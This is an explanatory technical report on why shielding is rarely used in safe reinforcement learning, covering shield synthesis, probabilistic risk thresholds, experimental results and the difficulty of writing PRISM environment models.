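# Why shielding is little used in reinforcement learning: the engineering barriers and the attempts to remove them

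## What is a shield, and what must its user supply?

Shielding is a method for keeping a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error, from doing harm both during and after learning. A shield is a component that blocks or replaces the agent's unsafe actions when the agent chooses them. A verification program works out beforehand which actions are unsafe, rather than the shield learning this from accidents. It does so from a mathematical model of the environment and a formal statement of what must not happen. The resulting classification of actions is therefore proven correct, as long as the model is right.

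Shielding dates from 2015 and has a well-developed theory, but few people seem to use it. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), who have helped to develop the method at Graz University of Technology, concede in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that it "has not seen a lot of applications in RL research yet". They attribute this to the expertise and engineering that a shield requires. Whether they are right depends on how a shield works and what a computer needs to produce one.

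### Reinforcement learning and unsafe exploration

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent observes the state of its environment at each time step and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Over many rounds, the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible in the long run. AlphaGo mastered the board game Go this way, and researchers have also applied RL to driving, manufacturing and finance.

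The usual mathematical description of such an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a survey by several of the method's originators, uses a delivery drone as its example. The states are cells on a map. If the drone flies north from a certain cell in a southwest wind, it reaches the next cell north with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind pushes it diagonally into a building.

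At first the agent does not know these probabilities. It learns what its actions do by taking them, including those that crash it into the building. A designer can attach a penalty to crashes, but the agent learns nothing from the penalty until it has crashed, and even full training does not guarantee that it will never choose a bad action. Könighofer and colleagues list two ways to change the agent's incentives: reshaping the reward, or adding a second cost that the agent must keep low. Shielding intervenes on the agent's actions instead of changing its incentives.

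### From circuits to learning agents

Shields began in hardware design. Verification tools often fail on complex chips because the chips have too many configurations. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed leaving the design unverified and attaching a small circuit, the shield, to its outputs. "Shield synthesis" means deriving this circuit automatically from a handful of critical properties.

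Bloem and colleagues give the example of a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may be complicated, with car sensors, pedestrian buttons and an algorithm that accounts for the weather, but the shield has to enforce only three rules. The two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other. If the controller's output would break a rule, for example by giving both roads green, the shield changes it to one that is allowed. Otherwise, the shield passes the output through. Bloem and colleagues require two things of any shield: correctness, meaning that the combined system always obeys the rules, and minimum interference, meaning that the shield changes the controller's output only when it must and as little as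 it can.

A learning agent is like an unverifiable circuit in that nobody can say in advance what it will do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) replaced the circuit with a learning agent and kept both demands. In the same year, *Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to people, with a shield that gives the human operator of an unmanned aircraft a list of safe choices. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) extended shields to environments in which chance plays a part and there may be no entirely safe action. The underlying idea is older. In supervisory control, a theory control engineers have had since the 1980s, a high-level controller disables certain actions of a lower-level one.

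### Absolute safety: solving a game backwards

If the requirement is that something must never happen, the synthesis program treats the environment as an opponent. It removes the probabilities from the MDP and lets the opponent choose any outcome that could follow an action. The result is a two-player safety game, which the agent wins if play never enters an unsafe state.

The program solves the game backward, starting with the set of unsafe states. It adds every state in which, whatever the agent does, the opponent has a reply that leads into the set. It repeats this step until there are no more states to add. The opponent can force an accident from any state in the final set. The states outside it form the winning region, and the shield permits exactly those actions that keep the agent in the winning region however the opponent replies. The running time grows linearly with the size of the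 game.

Because the computation runs backwards from the accident, the shield acts well before the accident is near. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether it is open or shut. To spare the valve, each setting must last at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because 6 litres may come in and none go out over the next three seconds. At the low end, it holds the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank may lose 3 litres in three seconds with the valve shut. The game used to compute this shield has 602 states, and the synthesis took less than a second.

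The guarantee covers only what the model allows. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, any event that contradicts the model counts as a win for the agent, so the program does not guard against it. If the modeller had assumed that at most 1 litre a second could flow in, the same computation would have permitted opening the valve at 96 litres, and the real tank could have overflowed even though the shield worked as designed.

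### Probabilistic safety: computing risk

Absolute safety is often impossible. For example, a drone cannot always avoid another aircraft that behaves erratically. A worst-case shield treats a rare gust of wind the same as a daily one, so it may block nearly every action. A probabilistic shield keeps the probabilities in the model and blocks an action only if its risk is too high.

The definition of risk takes two steps. For each state s, let m(s) be the smallest probability of reaching an unsafe state from s that any policy can achieve. The risk of taking action a in state s is then the average of m over the states that may come next, weighted by how likely each one is:

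risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × m(s′)

Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The risk of an action is thus the chance of an eventual accident if the agent takes it now and always makes the safest possible choices from then on.

The formula needs the values of m, and these depend on one another. An unsafe state has m(s) = 1. In every other state, m(s) equals the risk of the least risky action there, which depends on m in the neighbouring states. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) gives the standard solution, which is to take m as the smallest set of numbers that satisfies all these equations at once. It has to be the smallest because a state that only loops back to itself would satisfy its equation with any number. The usual way to find m is value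 iteration, which starts with 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others, then applies the equations repeatedly until the numbers settle.

Value iteration approaches the true risk from below, so stopping early understates it. For example, if a state's only action leads to disaster with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, disaster is certain in the long run, but ten rounds of value iteration put its probability at only about 0.65. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use refined versions of the algorithm that also compute an upper bound. TempestPy, the Python library that Pranger and Könighofer describe, likewise defaults to methods with guaranteed accuracy.

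Many shields count risk only over a fixed number of future steps, the horizon. With a horizon of h, the m(s′) in the formula becomes the smallest probability of an accident within the remaining h − 1 steps. Könighofer and colleagues explain in their survey that a shield with no horizon can become nearly as restrictive as an absolute one, because an event with a tiny probability at every step will almost surely happen given unlimited time. They suggest setting the horizon to the length of the mission or the expected life of the battery. Jansen and colleagues also limit the horizon because their model, learned from observed behaviour, is only approximate, and its errors accumulate as the horizon grows. They used a horizon of ten steps in their experiments.

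A stochastic game combines the two views of the environment. Some events follow known probabilities, while players assumed to be hostile, such as a pursuer, make other choices. The value m(s) is then the lowest accident probability that the agent can guarantee when these players try to raise it.

### Pre-shields, post-shields and the fallback

Once the program has stored these risks in a table, the shield looks them up and compares them with a threshold, the highest risk at which it still permits an action. Alshiekh and colleagues saw that this comparison can happen at two points in the agent's cycle, and called the two versions preemptive and post-posed shielding. Later authors mostly write pre-shield and post-shield.

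A pre-shield gives the agent a list of the actions whose risk is within the threshold, and the agent picks from that list. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action, then executes a different one if the risk of that choice exceeds the threshold. The wider literature on provably safe RL uses other names for these arrangements. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the first "action masking" and divides the second into "action replacement", which substitutes some safe action, and "action projection", which substitutes the safe action closest to the one the agent chose.

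A pre-shield works only with a learning algorithm that accepts a list of allowed or forbidden actions. Such versions exist for several popular algorithms, including proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, but not for all. A post-shield works with any algorithm, and even with an agent that has finished training, but it can make the reward ambiguous during learning. If the agent chose to turn left and the shield turned right, it is unclear which action should get the reward. Könighofer and colleagues advise in their survey that the reward should go to the action that the shield executed. Alshiekh and colleagues considered giving the rejected action either a penalty or the same reward as its replacement. The user must keep the shield after training in either case, since the final policy may still contain unsafe choices that the shield has been correcting.

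Sometimes no action is within the threshold, so the shield needs a fallback. Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield then permits the least risky action, or several if they tie. For their post-shield, the user writes the replacement rule, which may choose a fixed action such as braking, the safest action available, or the safe action that the agent rates highest.

### A world with three cells

A small world with a safe cell, an edge cell and lava illustrates all of this. The agent can stay in the safe cell forever without danger. On the edge it has two actions. "Retreat" takes it to the safe cell with probability 0.9, and "forward" leaves it on the edge with probability 0.9. With either action, it falls into the lava with probability 0.1. The requirement is that the agent never reaches the lava, with no limit on the number of steps.

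The lava has m = 1 and the safe cell has m = 0, so the risk of retreating is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. No plan that begins with "forward" has a lower risk, because that first move has a 0.1 chance of entering the lava and otherwise leaves the agent on the edge, where it still has to retreat. The edge therefore has m = 0.1, and the risk of going forward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

| Threshold | Actions within the threshold | What a pre-shield permits on the edge |
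|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | retreat, as the fallback |
| 0.15 | retreat | retreat |
| 0.2 | retreat and forward | retreat and forward |

With a post-shield and a threshold of 0.15, an agent on the edge that chose "forward" would be made to retreat. A threshold of 0.05 leads to the same behaviour there, but the agent then runs a risk of 0.1, twice what the user declared acceptable, and no shield can lower it by then. The shield has to intervene one step earlier. If the safe cell has an action that moves the agent to the edge, that action has a risk of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.05 rules it out and one of 0.15 allows it. An absolute shield would also rule it out, because on the edge the opponent can make the agent fall whichever action it takes. At a threshold of 0.2, the agent may go forward repeatedly, and Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic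 Safety in MDPs* that a shield of this kind does not keep the total risk of a run within the threshold.

The shield's decision also depends on its horizon. With a horizon of one step, both actions have a risk of 0.1, so a shield with a threshold of 0.15 lets the agent go forward. A horizon of two steps is already enough to give the risks calculated above.

Some papers express the threshold as something other than a maximum risk. *TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021), the paper on the synthesis tool that underlies TempestPy, uses a minimum probability of staying safe, so a risk limit of 0.15 becomes a safety level of 0.85. Jansen and colleagues compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield permits an action if its risk, multiplied by a number δ between 0 and 1, does not exceed the smallest risk available in that state. On the edge, δ = 0.5 permits "forward"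 (0.095 against 0.1) and δ = 0.6 blocks it (0.114 against 0.1). This rule always permits at least one action, so no fallback is needed, but raising δ makes the shield stricter, the opposite of raising a risk limit.

### The five inputs

Ordinary RL needs an environment that the agent can act in and a reward. A shield needs five further things from its user.

1. A model of the environment, with its states, actions and probabilities, in a language that a verification tool can read. TempestPy expects the PRISM language, in which the three-cell world would take only a few lines. For anything larger the user normally writes an abstraction, a smaller model that keeps only the features relevant to safety. For the drone, this would leave out the air temperature and the delivery address.

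2. A safety requirement, which identifies the unsafe states and sets the horizon. The user writes it in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. In TempestPy the line `Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]` requests the smallest probability of reaching a state with the label "unsafe" within 15 steps.

3. A threshold. The mathematics does not supply one, because how much risk is acceptable depends on what an accident would cost.

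4. A translation function, a piece of code that turns whatever the agent observes into a state of the model. If the agent in the three-cell world received exact coordinates, this function would have to work out from them whether it stood on the safe cell or the edge. Where the model is coarser than reality, the function must also round continuous measurements to the nearest state that the model contains.

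5. A hook in the training loop, so that the learning program consults the shield at every step. For a pre-shield, the hook passes the algorithm an action mask, a list of true and false values that marks the permitted actions. For a post-shield, it intercepts the chosen action and applies the user's replacement rule.

A separate Python implementation of the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues requires much the same from its user. Its documentation, *Probabilistic Shielding*, lists the transition probabilities, a function that labels the unsafe states, an initial safety bound, a function from observations to abstract states if the environment is not already discrete, and a wrapper around the environment that applies the shield during training.

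## How much is shielding used, and does it help learning where it has been tried?

Nobody seems to have counted the reinforcement learning projects that use a shield. The belief that few do is based mostly on statements by people who build shielding tools, and they have a reason to stress the obstacles their tools remove. The indirect evidence is limited, but it also suggests that few projects use shields.

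### What developers report

Pranger and Könighofer write that the main obstacle to using shielding is the lack of accessible software connecting shield synthesis to standard RL frameworks, and their paper introduces such software. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Debot, Venturato and colleagues in Leuven say of a different kind of shield that practical implementations "remain limited" and that most existing systems require highly specialised knowledge. They also present a codebase meant to help.

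In their 2025 survey, Könighofer and colleagues report that researchers first tried shields for learning agents in computer games and only recently in robotics and autonomous driving, work that the survey calls "first steps". The driving example comes from researchers who also work on safety filters, a related technique from control engineering, so this list may overstate the use of synthesized shields. Some shielding researchers have also approached industry. PrimaVera, a project that lists one of the survey's authors as a contact, offers organisations a toolkit for safe RL, but warns them that the safety procedures may be costly and that training may not improve.

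Research on shields, by contrast, is plentiful. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced a new method in August, and *RECREG* (2026) introduced another in October. Pranger and Könighofer see a lack of work that uses a shield as a means to some other end. This shortage is partly due to limits on where RL itself is used. Carr, Junges and colleagues point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) that people typically apply RL to games or train it in detailed simulations, because a learning agent's mistakes would be too harmful elsewhere.

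### Libraries and repositories

The software that safe-RL researchers share is a more independent sign of how much shielding is used. OmniSafe, Peking University's library of safe-RL algorithms, lists 35 entries under *Supported Algorithms*. Many give the agent a second signal, a cost, and teach it to keep that cost below a limit. None is a shield synthesized from a model. Three use control barrier functions, a control-engineering technique for keeping a system inside a safe set, so the library's scope does include methods of that kind.

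The same group maintains Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of test environments. Safety-Gymnasium's *About Safe RL* describes the field's task as learning from a constraint signal along with the reward signal. An agent trained this way learns what is unsafe by doing it. The environments are also hard to build a shield for. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that they have more than 40 continuous observation dimensions and provide no information about the system's dynamics. Anyone who wants to compare a synthesized shield with the library's other methods must first write a model of those dynamics. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* asks for common benchmarks partly because they would make it easier to start research in this area.

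Three repositories of shielding code have far fewer GitHub stars than two libraries from PKU-Alignment, the Peking University team. PKU-Alignment's OmniSafe has about 1,100 stars and its Safety-Gymnasium has 571. ERATOMMSD's *Dynamic Shielding*, the code for one shielding method, had five when a software index recorded it, and its developers had not changed it for over three years. The user AsgerHB's *Reproducibility Package* for a paper on shields in hybrid systems had three, and the same user's *State-space Transformation Shielding* had none. The comparison is a little unfair because the shielding repositories hold research code, while the Peking projects are maintained libraries. Stars also measure interest in a project rather than use of it.

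### The same idea without synthesis

A programmer can do some of a shield's work by writing a short function that produces an action mask. An algorithm that accepts action masks uses this one the same way it would use one from a model checker.

Debot and colleagues' shields are handwritten in this sense. The user writes a logic rule, and no program searches a model for distant dangers. Their rule for an agent walking beside a lava cliff is that a move is unsafe if there is lava in that direction. In their example, a sensor estimates the chance of lava as 0.1 on the left, 0.9 on the right and 0 below. Without the shield, the agent would go left with probability 0.1, right with 0.7 and down with 0.2. The shield multiplies each probability by the chance that the way is clear, which gives 0.09, 0.07 and 0.2, then divides by their sum to get 0.25, 0.19 and 0.56. The agent, which had preferred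 to go right, now goes down more than half the time.

Such a rule checks only the next move. That is enough if the agent can always stop or turn back just before reaching danger. It would fail for the hot-water tank, where the programmer would have to work out the safe level by hand. This is simple arithmetic for one valve, but with a pursuer or several interacting delays it becomes the calculation that synthesis automates. Handwritten rules therefore compare best with shields in simple environments, including some of the grids on which researchers demonstrate shields.

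Control engineers have their own versions of the idea, which they call safety filters or run-time assurance. A safety filter works much like a post-shield, and Oh and colleagues describe three main types:

- A predictive filter simulates the system a short way into the future before it lets an action through.
- A filter based on a control barrier function slows the system down as it approaches the boundary of a known safe set.
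- A reachability filter first computes the largest set of states in which the system can stay safe, then keeps the system inside it.

The largest safe set plays the same role as a shield's winning region. Oh and colleagues distinguish shields from filters by the state space they use. Developers synthesize shields on finite abstractions, whereas filters work directly on the original states, which are often continuous. An engineer who already has equations of motion can therefore use a filter without building a finite model. Oh and colleagues cite uses of reachability filters in robotic walking, air traffic control and car racing.

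Filters also have limits. The exact method for computing the largest safe set does not scale beyond six continuous dimensions, and approximating the set with a neural network loses the formal guarantee. Someone also has to design the filter. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) knew of only three RL environments that came with run-time assurance. They still preferred run-time assurance to pre-shields for their experiments because, they said, it works across more examples with fewer scaling problems.

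### The drone demonstrations

If shields did little to help agents, their low use would need no engineering explanation. Könighofer and colleagues' survey includes two demonstrations of their effects, both with a delivery drone in a small grid world. The agents learned with a version of proximal policy optimization (PPO) that accepts masks, using its default settings.

In the first, the drone must deliver a package without hitting buildings or a second drone. The shield is absolute and assumes that the second drone is trying to cause a collision. The agent earns a reward at the target, a penalty for each violation and a small penalty for each step. In results averaged over five runs, the shielded agent never violated the safety requirement and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took. The shield had taken over the hard part of the task, avoiding the other drone.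 The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and ended with a similar reward.

The second demonstration replaces the hostile drone with wind. Each cell has its own wind direction, with a 5% probability that the wind pushes the drone that way. The researchers computed probabilistic shields with a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations, as expected. The agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with a threshold of 0, which could take no risk.

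The routes help to explain this. Without a shield, the agent learned the shortest path, through a narrow gap where the wind could easily push it into a building. The two moderate shields still let it fly between the buildings, only slightly farther from the walls. The zero-risk shield made it fly all the way around the buildings, and the longer trip reduced its reward. A threshold that is too strict can cancel the gain in learning.

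Both worlds are small grids designed by the method's developers, who could give the shield an accurate model. Pranger and Könighofer's 2026 Minigrid experiments had similar results and the same advantage.

### When the agent cannot see everything

Carr and colleagues had earlier run a broader test on six grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Such an agent may not know which state it is in, so they added a state estimator, a program that tracks every state compatible with what the agent has seen and done. Their shield permits an action only if, whichever of those states the agent is in, it can still avoid the bad states with certainty and reach its goal. To compute the shield, they needed to know which transitions were possible, but not how probable each was.

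They tried five learning algorithms and gave the fullest results for REINFORCE, one of the oldest. The table shows its violations over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six tasks and counting at most one per episode. In the last two rows, the agent began with a shield that the researchers later removed, either all at once or by gradually lowering the probability of applying it from 1 to 0.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
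|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

The shield also sped up learning in most of the tasks, and one called Obstacle shows why. The agent must cross a maze of traps, and it earns its large reward only at the exit. An unshielded agent choosing at random lasts about 12 steps before it falls into a trap. With the shield it cannot fall in, and it reaches the exit after about 47 steps on average, so it begins to learn from the reward almost immediately, whereas the unshielded agent mostly learns about traps. Unshielded agents can also become too cautious. In a task called Avoid, where the agent must cross a grid patrolled by robots, one unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner that the robots could not reach and averaged a reward of −100, against a possible 991.

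The shield barely helped in Evade, where the agent has to reach an escape door before a faster robot catches it. Carr and colleagues found that the shield often restricted nothing. When it did forbid a move, the agent usually had another that was just as good, such as going east instead of south. The forbidden moves were also unlikely to end in a collision, even without a shield. Even with the shield, an agent choosing at random reached the door in only 8% of episodes, compared with about 1% without it.

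In another experiment, they let the agent see the full state, and REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks, even without a shield. Much of the shield's effect on learning speed therefore came from the difficulty of learning with a restricted view and rare rewards. A shield may save little time on an easier problem.

### Restricted exploration

Shields can also slow learning. Könighofer and colleagues note that visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task, and that a restrictive shield may keep it from finding the best policy. The usual remedy is to make the shield more permissive, for instance by relaxing its safety threshold as the agent improves.

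Oh and colleagues proved that an ideal filter does no lasting harm to learning. Their filter allows any action that is certain to keep the system inside the largest safe set, and replaces any other action with one that is. The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. If φ(s, a) is the action that the filter executes when the agent proposes a in state s, the agent in effect faces an ordinary MDP with transition probabilities P(s, φ(s, a), s′) and reward r(s, φ(s, a)). Any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs therefore also converges on this one. The filter makes every policy safe and leaves safe policies unchanged, so the best result with the filter equals the best result that any safe policy can achieve.

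An absolute post-shield computed from an exact model meets this definition of a perfect filter, but one computed from a coarse abstraction may not, because it can forbid safe actions. The theorem compares the agent only with other perfectly safe agents, so it is consistent with the drone that flew the long way round, which may well have been the best route with no risk. It also doesn't cover the speed of learning.

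Oh and colleagues ran experiments with a simulated car in Safety-Gymnasium, using five random seeds per method. One of their filters simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still stop safely. Agents trained with this filter committed no violations and matched or exceeded the final reward of unfiltered agents. They also learned substantially faster in a task that rewards driving fast around a circle inside four walls. The gain was smaller in a task of driving to a goal past a few pillars, because the shortest path was often safe. As with Evade, the benefit depended on how often the agent would otherwise have run into danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports faster training and higher rewards in a drifting task, where the car is always close to danger.

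Interventions can also be rough. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites abrupt braking and aggressive steering, and proposes changing the agent's action before an emergency manoeuvre becomes necessary. Checking every action also takes computing time, so Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) activate the shield only in regions where verification has found the agent's policy to be unsafe.

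### Misplaced credit and dependence

Hamilton and colleagues repeated earlier safe RL studies with the original code and found that some comparisons unfairly favoured the safe method, for example by tuning its settings but not those of the ordinary algorithm. Once they corrected for this, almost all the reported improvements disappeared. They then trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 configurations, and tested every trained agent 100 times both with and without its filter.

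One of their tasks is to dock a spacecraft in two dimensions under a speed limit that tightens as the craft nears its target. The next table gives results for PPO agents trained with a filter that hands control to a backup controller at the edge of a predefined safe set. The researchers switched the filter off for these tests, so the figures show what the agents themselves had learned.

| Training | Successful dockings | Speed violations per run |
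|---|---|---|
| No filter | 47% | 132 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 68% | 1.1 |
| Filter | 83% | 155 |
| Filter, penalty for each intervention | 89% | 1.2 |
| Filter, executed action recorded as the agent's own | 0% | 18 |

The last row shows results for crediting the executed action, as Könighofer and colleagues advise. With PPO, this training method stopped the agents from improving in almost every experiment. The runs in the table lasted only 18 steps on average, with a violation at nearly every step. Hamilton and colleagues suspect that frequent corrections near the boundary left the agents too little to explore. PPO also assumes that its own policy chose the actions it learns from, which is untrue when a backup controller chose them. Soft actor-critic, which can learn from other controllers' actions, did well with the same method on a pendulum but failed to improve at docking.

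The survey's advice therefore does not suit every algorithm. A pre-shield avoids the difficulty because the agent itself chooses the action that is executed. But replacing actions worked better than masking them in the benchmark from *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, so a pre-shield is not always the better choice.

The agents in the third row became dependent on the filter. They docked often, but without the filter they broke the speed limit on about two-thirds of their steps. They had not learned to slow down because the filter had always done it for them. Penalizing agents for each intervention reduced the violations to about one per run, but the penalty does not always work. With a different filter, agents trained with the penalty succeeded in 73% of dockings with the filter on and 46% with it off. Whether an agent became dependent also varied with the random seed.

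*CBF-RL* (2025) reports the same pattern with control barrier functions. Agents trained with only a filter did markedly worse once it was removed, while those that also had a safety term in their reward could reach the goal without it. Another remedy is to switch the shield off gradually, as Carr and colleagues did. A third is to keep the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that the agent learns strategies that seldom trigger it. Dependence on the shield matters less to a user who wants a guarantee, since the shield has to stay in place anyway.

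Hamilton and colleagues concluded from all their experiments that a well-designed reward generally matters more than safe exploration. Agents with a penalty and no filter were consistently among the best. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a more favourable result for run-time assurance, on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a quadrotor. Agents trained without it had to update their controls more often. On the cart-pole, they did so every 0.17 seconds, compared with every 0.31 seconds for agents trained with it. However, the experiment removed the penalty along with the filter, so we can't tell which of the two had helped.

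### What the benefits are worth

The most dependable benefit of shielding in these experiments is that it prevents accidents during training. How much this matters depends on how much harm an accident does. In a simulator, a crash only means a restart, so a researcher who works only there will judge a shield by learning speed and final reward. By those measures, a penalty added in a few lines of code may do nearly as well. Many RL researchers therefore have a reason to ignore shields that is unrelated to missing software.

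It does not explain the choices of engineers whose systems can break. A trained agent can still be dangerous. Carr and colleagues recorded 1,023 violations after learning in their experiments. Engineers who build robots and aircraft do put protective layers around their controllers, and many of them use safety filters, which need equations of motion or a simulator. A synthesized shield needs a finite model written for a verification tool, and few engineers already have one.

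## Why is the environment model hard to write?

Shield synthesis needs all the possible outcomes, with their probabilities, before it can start. Most RL researchers already have a simulator of their environment, but a simulator produces one outcome at a time, so they have to describe the environment a second time for a verification tool.

### One outcome at a time

Gymnasium environments, the standard kind in RL, have two main functions. `reset` starts a new episode. `step` takes an action and returns an observation, a reward, two flags that mark the end of an episode, and a dictionary of extra information. In a Gymnasium version of the three-cell world, the code for retreating from the edge might draw a random number between 0 and 1, move the agent to the safe cell if the number is below 0.9, and otherwise move it into the lava. When the learning algorithm calls `step`, it receives the cell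 the agent landed in, but no information about the other possible outcome or its probability.

A learning algorithm can work with this because it collects many samples, but the risk formula sums over every next state, so it needs the complete list for every action in every state. Sampling is a poor way to get that list because it can miss rare outcomes. Ten retreats in a row have a 35% chance of all ending in the safe cell, in which case a model built from them would omit the lava. If an action causes an accident once in 1,000 attempts, it takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The standard interface also has no function to set the environment to a chosen state, so sampling from a rare state requires reaching it first.

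*PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) concludes that verification tools that need a white-box model, one whose inner rules can be analysed, are impractical for most AI benchmarks. Its examples of black-box benchmarks include the Atari games and the MuJoCo robot simulations. Conversion is easy only from a formal model to an environment. COOL-MC and MoGym can present a formal model to a learning algorithm as a Gymnasium environment, but they cannot extract a formal model from an environment.

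"Black box" here describes only the interface, since much of this software is open source and a patient reader could work out the rules. For a grid world, this work can be automated, as Pranger and Könighofer have done for Minigrid. A physics engine is harder to model because it computes the next position of a robot's limbs by numerical integration over continuous quantities, so there is no finite list of states to copy out.

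### Statistical checking without a model

Gros and colleagues' own tool, PyDSMC, needs no model of the environment. It runs a trained agent many times in its ordinary environment and estimates a quantity the user chooses, such as the probability of a collision. In that case, it scores each run 1 if it ends in a collision and 0 if not, then averages the scores. It also computes a confidence interval and, by default, keeps running the agent until the margin of error is 5% of the estimate, at 95% confidence. This technique is called statistical model checking, although the only "model" it uses is the simulator.

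In one test, an agent had to cross a small grid with three moving obstacles. It reached the goal in 49% of runs and never hit anything. The average run lasted 112 of a possible 144 steps, and Gros and colleagues concluded from this that the agent often stood still until time ran out. The tool reported a confidence interval of exactly zero for the collision probability, which overstates the certainty, because its default method gives a zero-width interval whenever no run contains a collision. The tool's exact method would put the upper limit at about 0.4% after 1,000 runs without a collision.

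Such a figure describes one finished agent over whole runs. A shield needs a figure for each action in each state, calculated as if the safest possible actions followed rather than the ones this agent would choose. Each training update also changes the agent, so earlier estimates no longer apply. PyDSMC doesn't block any actions and can only count the collisions that happen.

### The three-cell world in PRISM

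To get a shield, someone has to write down the transitions. The three-cell world is written below in the PRISM language, including the optional action "approach", which takes the agent from the safe cell to the edge.

```
mdp

module world
  cell : [0..2] init 0;

  [stay]     cell=0 -> 1 : (cell'=0);
  [approach] cell=0 -> 1 : (cell'=1);
  [retreat]  cell=1 -> 0.9 : (cell'=0) + 0.1 : (cell'=2);
  [forward]  cell=1 -> 0.9 : (cell'=1) + 0.1 : (cell'=2);
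  [sink]     cell=2 -> 1 : (cell'=2);
endmodule

label "unsafe" = (cell=2);
```

The first line sets the model type to a Markov decision process. A module groups variables with the rules that change them, and a world with a pursuer would normally have a second module for the pursuer. The `cell` line declares a variable that starts at 0 and can be 0 (safe cell), 1 (edge) or 2 (lava). The states of a PRISM model are all the combinations of values its variables can take, and this model has only one variable.

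The next five lines are guarded commands. In the retreat command, the word in square brackets names the action. The condition before the arrow, `cell=1`, is the guard, which makes the action available only on the edge. The possible outcomes follow the arrow, each with its probability, and are separated by a plus sign. The prime in `cell'` marks the value after the step. An agent that retreats from the edge therefore lands in the safe cell with probability 0.9 and in the lava with probability 0.1. The `sink` command keeps the agent in the lava, since every state needs some way to continue.

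The last line attaches the label "unsafe" to the lava, so that the safety requirement can refer to it by name.

PRISM's notation is not hard, but using it requires a different way of thinking from Python. The modeller lists every possible next state rather than writing instructions to produce one. Pranger and Könighofer name writing the model as the second barrier to shielding, after missing software, because many RL practitioners do not know PRISM.

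A model checker can reject some mistakes, such as probabilities that do not add up to 1, but it cannot detect that a valid model describes the environment wrongly. Suppose the modeller types `cell'=1` instead of `cell'=2` at the end of the retreat command, so that a failed retreat leaves the agent on the edge. In this model, an agent that keeps retreating is certain to reach safety, so the computed risk of retreating falls from 0.1 to 0, and that of going forward falls from 0.19 to 0.1. A shield with a threshold of 0.15 then permits "forward", which it should block. Even with a threshold of 0.05, it lets the agent step from the safe cell to the edge, where the true risk of an accident is already 0.1.

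### What an abstraction may leave out

A modeller has to simplify most environments, though not one with only three cells. The modeller can safely drop a feature if it isn't part of the definition of an accident and doesn't influence any feature that is.

In Jansen and colleagues' version of Pac-Man, the model can leave out the dots, because they determine the score but don't affect where the ghosts go or whether a ghost catches Pac-Man. Each dot may be present or eaten, so every additional dot doubles the number of states. The full game has roughly 10^50 states, and about 10^12 remain without the dots. A model of the original arcade game would need at least a count of the remaining dots, because one of the ghosts speeds up when few are left.

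For absolute shields, Alshiekh and colleagues state what the abstraction of the environment must preserve. An observer function gives each real state a label, such as the water level in their example of a hot-water tank. The abstraction is sound if it allows every sequence of labels and actions that the real environment can produce. It may also allow sequences that the real environment can't produce. Their model lets the outflow take any value between 0 and 1 litre in each second, although real users of hot water probably follow some pattern. Such extra possibilities make the shield stricter than necessary, but the shield becomes unsafe if the model omits a real possibility, as when the modeller underestimates how fast water can flow into the tank.

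Probabilistic shields need accurate probabilities as well as a complete list of outcomes. For example, the edge cell might have a dry half, where a retreat fails with probability 0.01, and a wet half, where it fails with probability 0.19. If the model merges the halves and uses the average, 0.1, a shield with a threshold of 0.15 allows the agent to retreat even from the wet half, where the risk exceeds the threshold. To be safe, the model would have to use 0.19 for the whole cell.

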